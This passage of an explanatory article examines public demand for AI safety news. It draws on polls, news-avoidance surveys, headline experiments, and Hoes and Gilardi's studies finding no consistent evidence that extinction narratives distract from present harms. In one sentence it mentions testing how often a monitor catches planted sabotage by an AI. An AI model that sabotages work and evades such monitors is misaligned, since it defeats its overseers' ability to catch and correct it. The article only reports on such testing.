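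People also respond more strongly to questions about AI when the technology is near where they live. EconoTimes cites a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A local newspaper could probably find readers for a story about such a data centre without mentioning superintelligence.

### Who follows the news, and who avoids it

Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults had heard "a lot" about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. This measures exposure more than interest. Simon's search found AI in about a tenth of English-language news, so people would have heard about it without looking for it.

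Many people try to avoid news in general. In the Reuters Institute's survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories for its *Digital News Report 2025*, 40% said they sometimes or often actively tried to avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. Among these avoiders, the most common reason, given by 39%, was that news had a bad effect on their mood. About a fifth said there was nothing they could do with the information.

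A story about human extinction is very likely to annoy both groups of news avoiders. But the Reuters Institute asked about news as a whole, so its figures don't show how many people skip stories about AI risk. Some avoiders might welcome a calm explanation from a reporter they trust after a week of frightening headlines.

A newsroom can also lose interested readers to AI tools. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% of adults used chatbots to get news, and six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Some of these people will learn about a lab's safety problems from text generated by that lab's own product.

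### What people click on and pay for

Editors can learn more from readers' behaviour than from their survey answers. Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 headlines from Upworthy, an American site known for uplifting stories, which had shown different headlines for the same story to random groups of visitors. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, so a headline that would have had 1,000 clicks got about 1,023. The study wasn't specifically about AI, and a click doesn't show that the reader finished the story or came back.

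Far fewer people pay for news. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of people in 20 richer countries had paid for online news in the previous year, a share that had hardly changed for some time. It didn't ask what they would pay for AI coverage, and nobody else seems to have published a good survey on that. Even a good survey might overstate demand, because people can say they would pay $10 a month and then not subscribe.

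The behavioural evidence on AI is patchy. The Rundown AI, a free daily newsletter mostly about products and how to use them, advertised more than a million readers in 2025. That shows large demand for AI news, but readers who want to save time at work may have no interest in safety policies. In September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, reached the New York Times bestseller list. Thousands of people will evidently pay once to read about extinction, but a newspaper needs subscribers who keep paying every month, even when the news is routine, such as a revised testing protocol.

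General newspapers rarely publish readership figures by subject, and no outlet seems to have released them for AI safety stories. TIME's plan for a newsletter five days a week suggests that its editors expect demand for AI news, but they may be counting on advertisers and conference guests as much as on readers.

However, a desk would need few subscribers. One with an editor and two reporters would require about 6,771 extra subscriptions on the earlier estimate. If 73% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States are concerned about human survival, about one in 29,000 of those concerned would have to subscribe. National polls can't measure anything so rare, and a desk could succeed or fail whether the share of worried adults stays at 73% or falls to 40%.

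### Why a viral post is a poor guide

Coxon's resignation post had more than 150 million views within two days, but this does not prove enormous demand. Most of those views came because the platform's software put the post on people's screens. The post was free, took seconds to read, and reached people who thought it ridiculous as well as people who were frightened.

An invented example shows how quickly such an audience could shrink. Suppose each person saw the post three times, 1% of them opened a news article about it, 2% of those readers signed up for a newsletter on AI safety, and 3% of the newsletter's subscribers eventually paid:

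150,000,000 ÷ 3 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 300 paying subscribers

If all three percentages were twice as high, the answer would be 2,400, still well short of 6,771. The real rates could be higher or lower. The result depends almost entirely on the later steps, which the view count doesn't measure.

Earlier warnings are another reason for doubt. Mrinank Sharma also left Anthropic with a dire warning, in February 2026, but Coxon's audience seven months later was about 150 times as large. Demand for regular coverage can't have changed that much in that time. An editor would learn more from how many people opened a routine safety newsletter in late November, when nobody had resigned.

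### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the September coverage complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, had tested a version of this claim the year before. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one.

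The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They found all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

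Participants then judged existential risks, benefits, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the February experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up probability with seriousness, so in May they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

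The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, about the same as one reader in four moving up a point. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who had read the extinction headlines.

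| Rating of immediate harms | When | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

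A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would still expect three or four to look true by luck.

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the threshold after adjustment. The other is a fall of 0.42 in May, which only just misses the threshold and is the best evidence for distraction in the experiments. It did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The June coefficient and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

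Immediate harms also worried people more to begin with. In June, participants in every group rated them as more likely than existential harms and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although human extinction would be far worse. Some may have found extinction too unreal to rate.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi put it more fairly in the text, where they write that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went too far by treating the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

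### What the experiments could not test

Participants could give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but editors have limited space and legislators have limited time. A committee that spends its morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on fraud. Critics who talk about distraction often mean this competition for space and time.

The experiments also tested only people's immediate responses to five headlines, whereas television viewers in September 2026 heard about extinction night after night from employees of the companies involved. Repeated warnings could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them.

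*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which crowd out work on current harms. Its defenders would have to show that the talk caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry. They would also have to show that more investment means less attention to current harms, although companies have good reason to care about harms that damage their brands. Surveys of readers can't settle these steps because none of them is about what readers think.

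Researchers could test the newsroom version by counting stories. They would estimate how many articles about present harms an outlet would normally have published in September 2026, then compare this with what it did publish:

displacement = (expected present-harm stories − actual present-harm stories) ÷ extra extinction stories

Suppose an outlet would normally have run 40 stories about scams, bias and similar harms, but ran 34 while adding 30 about extinction. The displacement would be 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2, or one lost story for every five added. A negative number would mean that interest in extinction had increased coverage of other AI stories. The 40 is hard to estimate, because a war or an election could reduce coverage of scams in the same month.

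### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Reporters sometimes leave out doubts about a forecast because they fear losing readers' trust. The main experiments on this, by van der Bles and colleagues (2020), covered subjects such as unemployment, migration and global temperatures, not AI. The five experiments involved 5,780 people in total, and one took place on the BBC News website. Some people saw a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw a vague statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. The range reduced trust slightly or not at all, while the vague statement reduced it more.

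Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed earlier experiments on science communication and found a similar pattern. Reporting error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Disagreement among experts was the kind of uncertainty most likely to have a negative effect.

These findings create a problem for AI safety reporters. Reporters can easily give a range for a test result, such as how often a monitor catches planted sabotage, and the experiments suggest that doing so would not reduce readers' trust. But the uncertainty about catastrophic risk consists largely of disagreement among experts. Hiding that disagreement would be dishonest, and readers who discovered it later might trust the newspaper even less. Explaining which step of the argument the experts dispute might limit the loss of trust, but nobody seems to have tested that on news about AI.

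A range can also look more scientific than it is. The unemployment figures came from large surveys with a known margin of error, whereas Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of catastrophe is his judgement. A reader used to economic statistics could easily mistake it for a measurement.

### Does alarm lead to action or avoidance?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, and found that fear generally influenced attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average effect was modest, about 0.29 standard deviations. Messages worked better when they told people what they could do, and when they asked for a single act, such as getting a vaccination, rather than a lasting change of habit. The researchers found no group on whom fear reliably backfired.

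Frightening news does not always make people switch off, though many believe it does. Fear was more effective in the health experiments when people were also given something they could do about the danger. An anti-smoking campaign can tell smokers to quit, but a person who hears that AI may kill everyone within ten years has nothing comparable to do. The September stories gave readers no such action, and Forlini made almost the same complaint about Coxon's post at the time.

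The closest test on AI comes from people who want the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and support this with a test of messages on 1,063 respondents.

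Two of the four worked at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and they describe the test as validating what they already believed. Reacting to a message in a survey is also very different from joining a campaign. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to real behaviour, but their main article doesn't report the result.

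Their findings and Trippenbach's are compatible. Extinction headlines can make readers more concerned about extinction without getting them to act. Campaigners need people to act, so they should talk about jobs instead. Reporters have no duty to mobilise readers, and would be wrong to replace a true story about a failed safety test with one about unemployment because more people would sign a petition afterwards. They could still add a sentence for readers who want to act, such as the date of a hearing or the name of the agency that can demand the test results.
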